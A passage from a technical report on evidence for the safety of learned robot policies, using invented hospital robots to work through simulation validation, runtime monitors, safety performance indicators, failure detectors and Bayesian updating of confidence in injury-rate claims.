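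Better algorithms make the targeting more efficient but do not remove this need. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a method that adjusts its test distribution as it runs. In numerical examples, the method accurately estimated failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 with fairly few runs. The robots' maker has to estimate the probability of an injury ten times rarer than the rarest of these failures.

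DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the work of Dietrich and colleagues for a wider audience. DNV is an assurance and certification company, and one of its researchers co-wrote their paper. DNV points out that the proven limit holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the assumed mix of everyday conditions is right. No number of simulated runs can establish either of these.

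### Combining real trials with simulated ones

Researchers usually test a robot's skills on real hardware, in small numbers of trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate of only about 83%. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 trials of each robot. These numbers assume independent trials, but trials that share an operator or a setup may not be independent.

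Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small set of real trials to correct a large set of simulated ones. They run each real trial again in simulation, under conditions that match as closely as possible. Their estimate of the average score is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

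where $Y_i$ is the real score in trial $i$, $f_i$ the simulated score, $n$ the number of paired trials and $N$ the number of extra simulations. The second term is the simulated average, and the first corrects it by the average difference between simulation and reality. If a robot scored 80% over all the simulations, but 78% in the simulated half of the pairs and 70% in the real half, the estimate would be 72%.

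The researchers tested the method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm's policy had learned from 200 demonstrations, all with a tomato, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They tried 120 real objects, scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and then repeatedly drew 60 of the objects at random as the paired set. With real trials alone, the 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.187. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials. For π0, a general-purpose robot model, the saving was a little over 20%.

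The gain depends on how well simulation predicts the real result for the same object. The correlation between the two was 0.72 in the first test and 0.59 in the test with π0. When Badithela and colleagues left out one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. More simulation does not solve this. They ran up to 50,000 simulated trials for π0, but the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty was about the correction, and only more real trials can reduce it.

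This is useful for success rates of 70%, but it does not work for injury rates of one per million. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all of sixty paired trials, they could still disagree in 5% of encounters. Showing directly that the simulator misses no more than one injury per million encounters would take three million paired trials, and a maker with that much real-world data would not need the simulator. Simulated evidence about very rare injuries therefore has to rest on comparisons of frequent events, such as how late the robot detects a person, how long it takes to stop and how closely it passes.

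### Checking the simulator against reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence because real failures don't show up in it. One that is harder or cruder than reality gives false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults the real system does not have. For a safety case, false confidence is much worse, though a maker who has investigated enough false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

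Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real tests of automated driving. About 94% report some check or measurement, but the checks are often narrow. Only 61 studies report more than one of the following: how well the simulated sensor data match real data, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves and how safe the outcome is. A simulated camera image can look almost exactly like a photograph while the software brakes half a second later than it would on the road, but crude images may not matter to a system that relies mainly on radar. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that reducing one difference does not by itself show that a simulated test and a real one would have the same result.

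The robots' maker should therefore compare whole encounters. Staff could walk past a real robot along fixed routes, some with crutches and some pushing beds, and the maker could replay those routes in the simulator. The maker needs to choose the routes before seeing the results and to set some aside that are never used to adjust the simulator. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until their robot performed as well as possible. This was fairly harmless in their study because the paired trials would correct any resulting overestimate of performance, but a maker who did the same without paired trials could produce false confidence.

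Engineers can also change the simulator and see whether the conclusion holds. Suppose the simulated injury rate is 0.4 per million encounters, and it rises to 2 per million when the robot needs 20% more distance to stop. The claim then depends on the braking model, and the maker should measure braking distances on real hospital floors, including freshly mopped ones. If the rate barely changes when the simulated lighting does, the lighting model doesn't need much more work. These tests can only find errors in the parts of the simulator that somebody thought to vary. If no simulated visitor ever walks backwards while talking to a patient, varying floor friction will not reveal that omission.

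A simulator usually consists of several linked models. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five frameworks for assessing credibility, including the European Commission's rules for approving driverless vehicles, and found that all five assess models one at a time. Small errors can add up once the models are connected. If the simulated camera and the simulated brakes each respond 50 milliseconds too early, a simulated robot moving at 1.5 metres per second stops 15 cm sooner than the real one would, and some of the simulated near misses would be contacts in reality. The paper describes the Commission's rules as general and qualitative, more suited to showing compliance than to scientific rigour.

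### Learned world models

Some developers now use world models, neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes and then generate new scenes. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives NVIDIA's Cosmos as an example. Building a physics-based simulation of every ward takes a lot of work, whereas a world model can set up a scene from a picture or description. Badithela and colleagues find this attractive but note that such models hallucinate and still have trouble with real-world dynamics.

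Rare accidents are harder still to simulate with a world model, because recordings contain very few of them. A physics simulator has equations for a collision with a walking frame even if nobody has ever filmed one. A world model has to extrapolate from other scenes, so its output is least reliable in the encounters that matter most to a safety claim. If the maker trained the navigation policy and the world model on the same recordings, some kinds of people may be missing from the training data of both, and the simulated tests would not reveal the resulting gap in the policy.

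World models may still be useful for finding failures, since engineers can check each one with a real robot and a dummy. Using them to estimate a failure rate would require evidence that they generate rare situations in roughly the right proportions and with the right outcomes, which is hard to get for the reasons above.

### What the UN rules ask of makers

According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), UN Regulations No. 152, 157 and 171 on driver assistance and automated driving already allow virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical tests at the same facility. The paper describes a test site that puts a real car among simulated ones. The site was designed with these rules in mind, but its builders have not yet measured how closely the simulation matches reality.

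UN Regulation No. 185, the new rule for approving automated driving systems, goes further. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the regulation, like a parallel Global Technical Regulation, requires makers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing and to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months.

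Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, explains the draft of the parallel regulation in more detail. As London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, describes it, makers have to document:

- the simulation tools and the situations for which they are suitable
- their limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- estimates of numerical error
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any difference between simulated and real results

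No particular level of accuracy is required, but a simulation's quality has to be proportionate to the risk. London thinks high stakes call for the most accurate simulation possible, which is a product rFpro sells. A proposed amendment from June, which the UN's vehicle rules body lists as UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would make explicit the duty to document each tool's limitations. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers how to assess simulation credibility. According to the meeting notes published with it, both regulations rely less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the safety case and monitoring after approval.

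Without a pass mark, an approval authority needs another way to decide whether a simulator is good enough. A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506, may help. Highways News reports that it examines how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it and how the maker uses it, and that it can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. ISO (2026) states that the standard does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, so an authority will need separate evidence for the sensor and braking models. Where the UN rules leave the required accuracy open, the maker could derive it from the claim. If the claim still holds when the robot takes 20% longer to stop, a braking model accurate to within 5% is good enough.

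### When old results go out of date

A simulated result belongs to one version of the system, one version of the simulator and one assumed mix of conditions. If any of these changes, part of the evidence lapses, but usually not all of it:

| Change | What goes out of date | What the maker can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained policy | Simulated outcomes and the real trials of the old policy | The simulated scenarios, and the tests of parts that have not changed, such as the brakes |
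| A new simulator version | Simulated outcomes and their comparison with real trials | Records of the real trials, to replay in the new version |
| Different surroundings, same software | The weights | Simulated outcomes, if the old runs covered the new conditions |
| A real injury of a kind that no run produced | The estimated rate, and the claim that the search was complete | The runs, as evidence about the other kinds of injury |

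A change of surroundings can be the easiest kind to deal with. Suppose a hospital moves its rehabilitation ward, and people with walking frames now come round blind corners in two encounters per 10,000 instead of one. The maker doubles the weight of those simulation runs, and the estimate rises from one injury per million to two. This takes no new runs, so the maker knows the same day that the claim has failed for that hospital.

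After a simulator update, the maker can rerun a fixed sample of old scenarios, including all the known injuries and near misses, and count how many results change. Some results may change even between two runs of the same version, because simulators are not always deterministic, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note. If 3 results in 1,000 differ between two runs of the old version and 40 differ between the old and new versions, the update matters, and the maker has to replay the real trials and estimate the injury rate again.

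A new policy is the most expensive change to test. Badithela and colleagues found that the gap between simulation and reality depends partly on the policy under test, so a simulator that was adequate for version 3 may not be adequate for version 4. For example, retraining may have taught version 4 to use reflections on polished floors, which version 3 ignored and the simulator renders poorly. Each version therefore needs at least a small set of new paired trials.

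Stanford Law School recommends recording the simulator versions behind each piece of evidence and repeating the tests and validation after every material change, but it does not define "material". For a retrained policy, the maker could set in advance how many results may change in a standard set of scenarios before the full tests must be repeated. That set will become a less reliable test if the maker also uses it for training. A policy trained on the 400 injuries that a search found may pass all 400 scenarios and still hit someone who comes round the corner half a second later than in training, so the maker needs to test it on new scenarios.

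## Runtime monitoring and the check against real use

Once the robots are working, the maker can compare the safety case with what happens in the corridors. Some runtime monitors take control of a single robot within a fraction of a second to prevent an injury. Others test the claims and assumptions in the safety case without intervening, often over weeks and across the whole fleet. An emergency stop protects the person in front of the robot but doesn't show whether the claimed contact rate is right. The maker can check that rate with a weekly count of contacts, though the count comes too late to help anyone already hurt.

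### Monitors that take control

In a runtime assurance architecture, engineers pair a learned controller, which they cannot fully verify, with a much simpler one that they can, and a monitor decides which of the two steers. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, Simplex, in the 1990s, partly so that operators could install new control software in a running system without relying on it completely. On one of the invented robots, the monitor would repeat these steps many times a second:

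1. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in the robot's path, and sensors in the wheels measure its speed. Neither measurement passes through the learned policy.
2. The monitor calculates how much room the robot needs to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the robot travels 30 cm before the brakes act and another 75 cm while they do. Someone walking towards it at the same speed covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the robot needs 2.85 metres.
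3. If there is less room than that, the simple controller takes over and brakes. Otherwise the policy's command goes to the wheels unchanged.
4. The policy gets control back when the path has been clear for two seconds.

This rule would stop the robot for almost everyone it met. At 0.5 metres per second the robot needs only about 1 metre, so the maker would probably have the simple controller slow the robot down first and stop it only if someone came closer.

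The arrangement makes updates easier, because the evidence about the scanner, the rule and the brakes still applies after the policy is retrained. But the robot may need these safeguards more often. If the monitor fails in one dangerous approach out of 1,000, a policy that produces ten times as many dangerous approaches will cause ten times as many contacts.

Engineers can sometimes prove that such a rule works, but only for the robot and floor they have modelled. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, describe overriding a controller's unsafe commands as a rigorous method when the machine moves as its mathematical model predicts. On a freshly mopped floor where the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², it travels almost 40 cm further while braking, and the proof no longer covers it. Kim and colleagues also find weak formal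 support for long tasks that involve physical contact, and they describe as immature the methods that step in when a learned policy is uncertain.

The scanner can miss things too. If it scans at ankle height, it will not detect the footboard of a bed that sticks out above the wheels. It also can't help when somebody steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead. Braking isn't always the safe choice, since a stationary robot may block a resuscitation team, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The two-second delay before the policy gets control back guards against the rapid switching that Gohar and colleagues described in their drone.

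Shared blind spots are harder to notice. Suppose the policy and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail for one person in a million. But dark clothing may reflect too little light for either the camera or the laser to detect. If the scanner also misses half the people the policy overlooks, both fail for one person in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Testing the scanner on people in general won't reveal this, so the maker has to test it on the people the policy overlooked. The safety case should include the claim that the two fail independently as a side claim with its own evidence.

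### Safety performance indicators

Monitors that test the safety case use data the robots log, such as distances to people, encounters per hour and emergency stops. They compare a number calculated from the logs with a threshold and alert engineers when a particular claim may be false. A monitor can fail because the threshold is too loose, the logged quantity differs from the one in the claim, or data are missing. A robot that has stopped sending logs looks the same as one with nothing to report, so missing logs should trigger a separate alarm.

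UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to build such measurements into the safety case as safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reviews the standard's clauses on them. An indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and a link to one claim. For the robots, the average number of encounters per hour, with a threshold of 10, would be linked to the claim that they work only in the conditions that the trials covered. The paper treats a breach as showing that the claim is false, which is too strict for a rate because a count can exceed its threshold by chance. It also stresses that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold.

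Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators count events that tend to precede harm, such as unexpected emergency stops, so every takeover by the simple controller also supplies data for this monitoring. UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. It also requires makers to record which version of a component each measurement came from, and to consider at every software update whether the indicators need to change. It highly recommends comparing the harm predicted by the leading indicators with the harm that followed, so that makers can correct the predictions.

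### An indicator for close passes

The robots' safety case allows one contact in 10,000 encounters. To get an earlier warning, the maker also limits passes closer than 0.3 metres to one in 10,000 encounters. Every contact counts as such a pass, so a fleet that meets this limit also meets the limit on contacts.

The fleet has 140,000 encounters a week, so the limit allows 14 close passes. The count varies by chance, and an alarm at 15 would go off in many weeks when nothing had changed. The maker flags any week with 21 or more:

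| True rate of close passes | Average per week | Chance of a flag in any one week |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 7 | Almost none |
| Exactly at the limit | 14 | 5% |
| One and a half times the limit | 21 | 53% |
| Twice the limit | 28 | 93% |

At the limit, the 5% false-alarm rate means two or three false alarms a year. The calculation assumes that close passes happen independently. If they cluster, for instance on days when a ward is short of staff, there will be more false alarms. Monitoring close passes is still far better than counting injuries. A flag at two injuries in 50 days would have a 26% chance of a false alarm and would catch a doubled injury rate only 59% of the time.

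The robot measures these distances itself, so its logs can also miss close passes. Suppose the maker puts cameras in a few corridors and they record 40 close passes, but the robots' logs contain only 30 of them. If the logs miss the same share everywhere, a fleet at twice the limit logs 21 close passes in an average week instead of 28, and the chance of catching the problem within a week falls from 93% to 53%. The missing passes are probably the worst ones, because a robot that hasn't detected a person neither records the distance nor slows down.

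A fleet total can also hide a problem at one site. Suppose the robots work in 20 hospitals, ten in each, and a renovation in one hospital makes close passes there ten times as frequent. The fleet's average rises from 14 to about 20 a week, which triggers the flag in fewer than half of weeks. Counting each hospital separately works better. If the maker flags any hospital with three or more close passes in a week, it would catch the renovated hospital in 97% of weeks but would also have at least one false alarm in about half of all weeks. With a threshold of four, it would still catch the renovated hospital in 92% of weeks, and would have false alarms in only 11%.

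The same counts can test the simulator. If the simulation predicted five close passes a week and the robots log 12, the fleet is still within its limit. But if the prediction were right, a count of 12 or more would occur in only about one week in 180. The maker would then have good reason to doubt the simulated injury rate, because it depends on the same models of how people and robots move.

### The argument for relying on indicators

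A maker who uses indicators to keep a safety case valid is making a further argument, which Ratiu and colleagues, most of them engineers at Volkswagen companies, write out in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that the indicators are part of the safety management system, the audited processes by which an organisation finds, controls and reviews safety risks, and keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three sub-claims support it:

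- The indicators cover enough of the safety case. Lagging indicators capture every incident and near miss at the level of the whole system, and leading ones give warning early enough to act.
- The maker collects breaches reliably, analyses them promptly and looks for the root cause of each.
- The response is adequate, whether it changes the safety case, the operation of the fleet or the system itself.

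They then attack their own argument with 11 objections. The most general is that no set of indicators may be good enough for a complex machine in a changing environment. For each objection they propose at least one further monitor that looks for signs that the objection is right. Four of these "meta-indicators", applied to the hospital robots, would look like this:

| What the monitor detects | What is probably wrong | Invented example |
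|---|---|---|
| A loss without any breach lower down in the safety case | The indicators miss a cause of harm | A robot injures a patient in a month with normal counts |
| A new breach before the team has analysed the last one | The team cannot keep up | The count reaches 21 three weeks in a row |
| A breach with no identifiable cause | The maker collects too little data | The logs contain distances but no pictures |
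| Further breaches after a response | The response did not work | Robots slow down at one corner, and the count stays high |

The second and fourth monitors seem the most useful, because the maker can act on them before anyone is hurt. The first goes off only after an injury, and it is too sensitive for rare injuries. The safety claim for the robots allows about seven injuries a year, so a fleet that met the claim exactly could set off this monitor about seven times a year. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and have not yet tested the meta-indicators on a real product.

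### Whether near misses predict harm

The close-pass indicator has a logical link to contacts but not to injuries. The robots might keep their distance from people more often and still hit frail people harder. Most leading indicators have no logical link even to contacts. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research company TRL, recommends combining leading and lagging indicators for automated vehicles. Leading indicators produce much larger datasets, but their correlation with risk is "yet to be established", and nobody can establish it until the vehicles are on the road. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking and crash risk on stretches of road, treats this correlation as central to any safety measure that isn't based on crashes.

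In October 2026, the European Commission submitted a paper on indicators for automated driving to a UN working group. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that lists documents from such meetings, the Commission tested several indicators on recordings of ordinary driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It measured how well they distinguished crashes from normal driving by AUC, the probability that an indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an AUC of 0.883. Time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed, had an AUC of 0.832.

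These results are good evidence that both quantities contain information about danger, and a maker choosing what to log could reasonably start with them. But the gap is always short just before a rear-end collision, so any measure of distance will separate crashes from normal driving to some extent. A fleet indicator works only if vehicles that usually keep shorter gaps crash more often later, and an automated car that reacts faster than a person might keep shorter gaps and crash less.

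Crashes are also rare, which an AUC does not take into account. An indicator with an AUC of 0.88 might catch 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If there is one crash for every 10,000 ordinary stretches of driving, it flags 2,000 ordinary stretches for every 0.8 crashes it catches, so about one flag in 2,500 is a crash. The indicator is then useless as an alarm in the car, but its weekly average across a fleet might still be useful if that average rises when the risk does.

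Near misses have no natural definition, so someone has to decide what counts. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes how crashes and near-crashes were identified in SHRP 2, a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over about 34 million miles. Algorithms searched the data, and people then checked the video and labelled the events. An event counted as a near-crash only if it required an evasive manoeuvre. That definition excludes a car missing a cyclist by 10 cm when neither the driver nor the cyclist notices, even though such an event may be the most useful warning.

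A more direct test would measure the indicator in one period and the harm in the next. The robots' maker could check whether hospitals with more close passes in spring have more contacts in summer. At the permitted rate there would be up to 360 contacts in half a year, enough to detect a strong relationship. There would be only three or four injuries, so the evidence linking contacts to injuries would still come mostly from the impact tests.

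### Detecting the failures of learned policies

A third source of warnings is the learned policy itself. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. At each step, a failure detector calculates a score from the model's internal states or by comparing successive planned movements. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can stop or call for help.

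The threshold usually comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits from past cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) records the highest score in each calibration run of a task and sets a threshold that 90% of the runs stay below. If the calibration runs are all successful, about 10% of later successful runs should cause a false alarm, as long as later runs resemble the calibration runs. This method does not guarantee any limit on missed failures, which matter most for a safety case.

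Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a detector that limits both kinds of error. They trained it on the part of each failed run before the failure, to teach it what leads up to one. They scored detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20%. On a real robot arm, their detector scored 47.6% on familiar tasks but only 25.8% on a new one, which was slightly better than the other detectors they tried on the arm and not much better than chance.

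The error limits also held less often on new tasks. In simulation, the ordinary method kept false alarms within the chosen limit in 57 to 71% of test runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. With Podolinsky and colleagues' method, the limits held on familiar tasks in every run where it certified a threshold, and on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of such runs. These figures are rough because there were only 14 runs. In four to seven of them, depending on the limit, their method set no threshold because the detector was not good enough. This result is valuable for a safety case because the maker learns before deployment that the claim about the detector has no support.

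Limits on both errors also make it possible to calculate how often an alarm is right. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of failures that cause an alarm and FPR the share of successes that do. Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee that 58 to 71% of alarms were real on familiar tasks, but their robots failed often. Suppose a detector on the hospital robots catches 90% of dangerous encounters and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others, which would be excellent by current standards. If one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, there are two a day across the fleet, and the staff get about 1,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 560 is real. People who answer alarms like these soon stop looking, a problem known as alarm fatigue. For half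 the alarms to be real, the detector could give only one false alarm in about 11,000 ordinary encounters.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar gap. They covered part of a simulated robot's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained a detector on its internal states. The detector distinguished the steps just before a failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972. With an undisturbed image, it still averaged 3.32 warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot also failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes, but no operator could respond to three warnings in every attempt. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead, the AUC fell to 0.689. They tested the detector on the same tasks and starting positions as in training, so they describe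 the results as separating failures after the fact, not predicting new ones.

In unfamiliar conditions, a failure detector can do worse than a rule that always predicts failure. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested an existing detector on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The detector's F1 averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings, whereas always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 because more than half the attempts failed. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With a second robot policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. The method helps only if the maker predicts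 roughly what will change.

*EqC* (2026) argues against having a robot call for help whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, because a capable policy often copes with such scenes and staff would take over unnecessarily. Policies also fail in familiar scenes, for example when an object slips. Going off course is not always a failure either, and *FailureSpot* (2026) separately labels attempts in which the robot deviates, recovers and completes the task. Using several detectors together covers more kinds of failure, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which pairs a detector for erratic movement with one for lack of progress, warns that false alarms may add up and that both detectors may miss some kinds of failure.

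Missed failures are hard to count. In the example above, the detector misses one dangerous encounter every five days, and somebody would have to review about 95,000 encounters without an alarm to find it. An AI model could review the recordings instead, but *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found this unreliable. It tested 13 models on whether they could tell if 2,197 recorded robot attempts had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts actually make contact, and when the evidence was ambiguous the models tended to report success. Newer models may do better, but judging whether a robot brushed against a patient's arm also depends on detecting contact. Podolinsky and colleagues also used a Gemini model to mark when each failure began, so their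 measure of timely detection depends partly on another AI system's judgement.

A detector that reads a policy's internal states also needs retraining for each new version of the policy. Training the one by Podolinsky and colleagues takes about seven seconds and calibrating it takes a few milliseconds, but collecting the data takes much longer because the detector has to learn from the new version's failures. Before version 4 of the navigation policy reached any ward, the maker would have to let it fail many times, in simulation or with dummies, to find out how well the detector worked.

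## How new evidence changes confidence in a safety claim

Monitoring data are useful in a safety case only if the maker can work out how much the data should raise or lower confidence in a claim. The simplest data to interpret are hours of operation in which nobody is hurt. If the invented robots run for 300,000 such hours, which takes the whole fleet 150 days, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the injury rate is at most one per 100,000 hours.

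This means that robots with an injury rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without an injury. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that the two statements are radically different. Suppose 100 makers run this test, ten with robots that practically never hurt anyone and 90 with robots just over the limit. All ten safe fleets pass, but so do four or five of the others, so almost a third of the fleets that pass are unsafe. To get the probability that a particular claim is true, an assessor has to say how plausible it was before the test.

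### Updating a prior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the injury rate before seeing the data. The data then turn the prior into a posterior. A convenient prior for a rate is the Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, here a number $a$ and a number of hours $T$. After $k$ injuries in $t$ hours, the update is simple addition:

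$$\text{Gamma}(a,\;T)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Gamma}(a+k,\;T+t)$$

Suppose the assessor of the robots chooses Gamma(1, 100,000 hours), perhaps on the strength of the simulated injury rate. This prior has an average of one injury per 100,000 hours, and it gives the claim a probability of 0.63. The fleet then works for 100 days, or 200,000 hours:

| Injuries in 200,000 hours | Posterior | Probability that the claim holds |
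|---|---|---|
| None | Gamma(1, 300,000) | 0.95 |
| One | Gamma(2, 300,000) | 0.80 |
| Two | Gamma(3, 300,000) | 0.58 |

One injury lowers the probability but doesn't refute the claim, because a fleet exactly at the limit would average two injuries in that time. Raising the probability from 0.80 back to 0.95 would take about 87 more days without an injury.

The prior carries the same weight as 100,000 injury-free hours, or 50 days of work by the whole fleet. An assessor who gave it twice that weight would reach 0.95 confidence after only 50 days of operation. The result therefore depends substantially on the weight the assessor chose before any robot entered a ward.

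### When the software changes

After those 200,000 hours without an injury, the maker replaces version 3 of the navigation policy with version 4. If the old hours still count in full, the probability stays at 0.95, and if none of them count, it falls back to 0.63. If a quarter of them count, the posterior is Gamma(1, 150,000 hours) and the probability is 0.78. Version 4 then needs 75 injury-free days to bring the probability back to 0.95, compared with 100 days if none of the old hours count.

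In practice, assessors tend to either reuse all earlier evidence or discard it all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise this approach because full reuse can lead to overconfidence and discarding everything wastes costly evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) favours discarding. It requires tests to use the same software version as the claim, and it expresses doubt that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component can be reused, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

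Discarding all the hours from earlier versions is the safe default, and it adds only 25 days for a maker who rarely updates. But if a maker retrains every 90 days, no version ever reaches a probability of 0.95. If a quarter of the hours carried over each time, and nobody was hurt, the probability would eventually swing between about 0.80 just after an update and 0.97 just before the next one. Such a maker has a strong incentive to claim a larger fraction, so somebody else should approve it before the new version's results come in.

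The arithmetic gives no help in choosing the fraction. One way to see what a quarter means is to suppose that version 4 either injures people exactly as often as version 3 or is so different that the old record is irrelevant. A probability of 0.78 then corresponds to a 46% chance that the two versions are equally safe. An engineer can argue about that number using several kinds of evidence:

- *What has stayed the same.* The speed limiter, the bumper and the emergency braking don't depend on the policy. If they prevent most injuries whatever the policy does, much of the old record still applies.
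- *How the two versions compare on the same encounters.* The maker can replay real encounters with both versions in the simulator and repeat some of them with a dummy.
- *What happened after earlier updates.* If the rate of close passes stayed about the same after 11 of the last 12 retrainings and doubled after the other, a large change is possible but unusual.

None of this evidence concerns injuries directly, and a rare new kind of failure might not appear in any of it. The fraction is therefore a judgement, and the safety case should present it as a side claim with its own evidence and defeaters.

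### Assuming the worst prior

The Gamma prior is far more detailed than any assessor could defend. It assigns a probability to every possible range of injury rates, but the assessor may only be prepared to say something like "I am 90% sure that the robots meet our design goal". Conservative Bayesian inference starts from that one statement and finds, among the infinitely many priors that fit it, the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others in London developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection equipment.

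With no failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two points. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most a goal $\varepsilon$, and the claim is a looser limit $p$. The worst prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at the goal and everything else just above the limit, because that is where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. After $n$ failure-free miles or hours, the confidence in the claim is at least

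$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough to show that they are at least as safe. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million. For the robots, with a design goal of one injury per million hours, the same formula gives:

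| Confidence that the robots meet the goal | Injury-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the claim | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 | 42 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 87 |
| 50% | 327,000 | 164 |
| 10% | 571,000 | 286 |

The method makes it obvious when an assessor has said too little. If the assessor states only that the claim has a 63% chance of being true, confidence stays at 63% however long the system operates. The worst prior then puts 63% of its weight exactly at the limit and 37% just above it, and operation cannot distinguish the two. The Gamma prior also started at 63% but reached 95%, so the whole gain depended on its shape, which nobody had argued for.

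Injuries are harder for this method to handle. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure of the goal and the fleet works for 200,000 hours. With no injuries, confidence in the claim is 98%. With one injury, it depends on the floor, which is the lowest injury rate the assessor thinks any such robot could achieve. Confidence falls to 39% if the floor is one injury per 10 million hours, and to less than 1% if it is one per billion hours. This is because the worst prior now puts the safe robots at the floor, where an injury is almost impossible, so a single injury is strong evidence that the robot is not safe. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. After 43 deaths, their method needs 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the classical calculation needs 5 billion. They defend this as in the interest of public safety, but a fleet allowed seven injuries a year will certainly have some,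 and the verdict then depends mostly on the floor.

The method can also carry evidence across versions. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is easier to discuss than a fraction of hours. The results can be strange, though, because a long injury-free record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. Suppose an assessor of the robots is 90% sure that version 3 met the goal and 90% sure that version 4 is no worse. With no operating hours, confidence in the claim for version 4 is 80%. It rises to 85% if version 3 has 200,000 injury-free hours, but falls to 52% if version 3 has 2 million.

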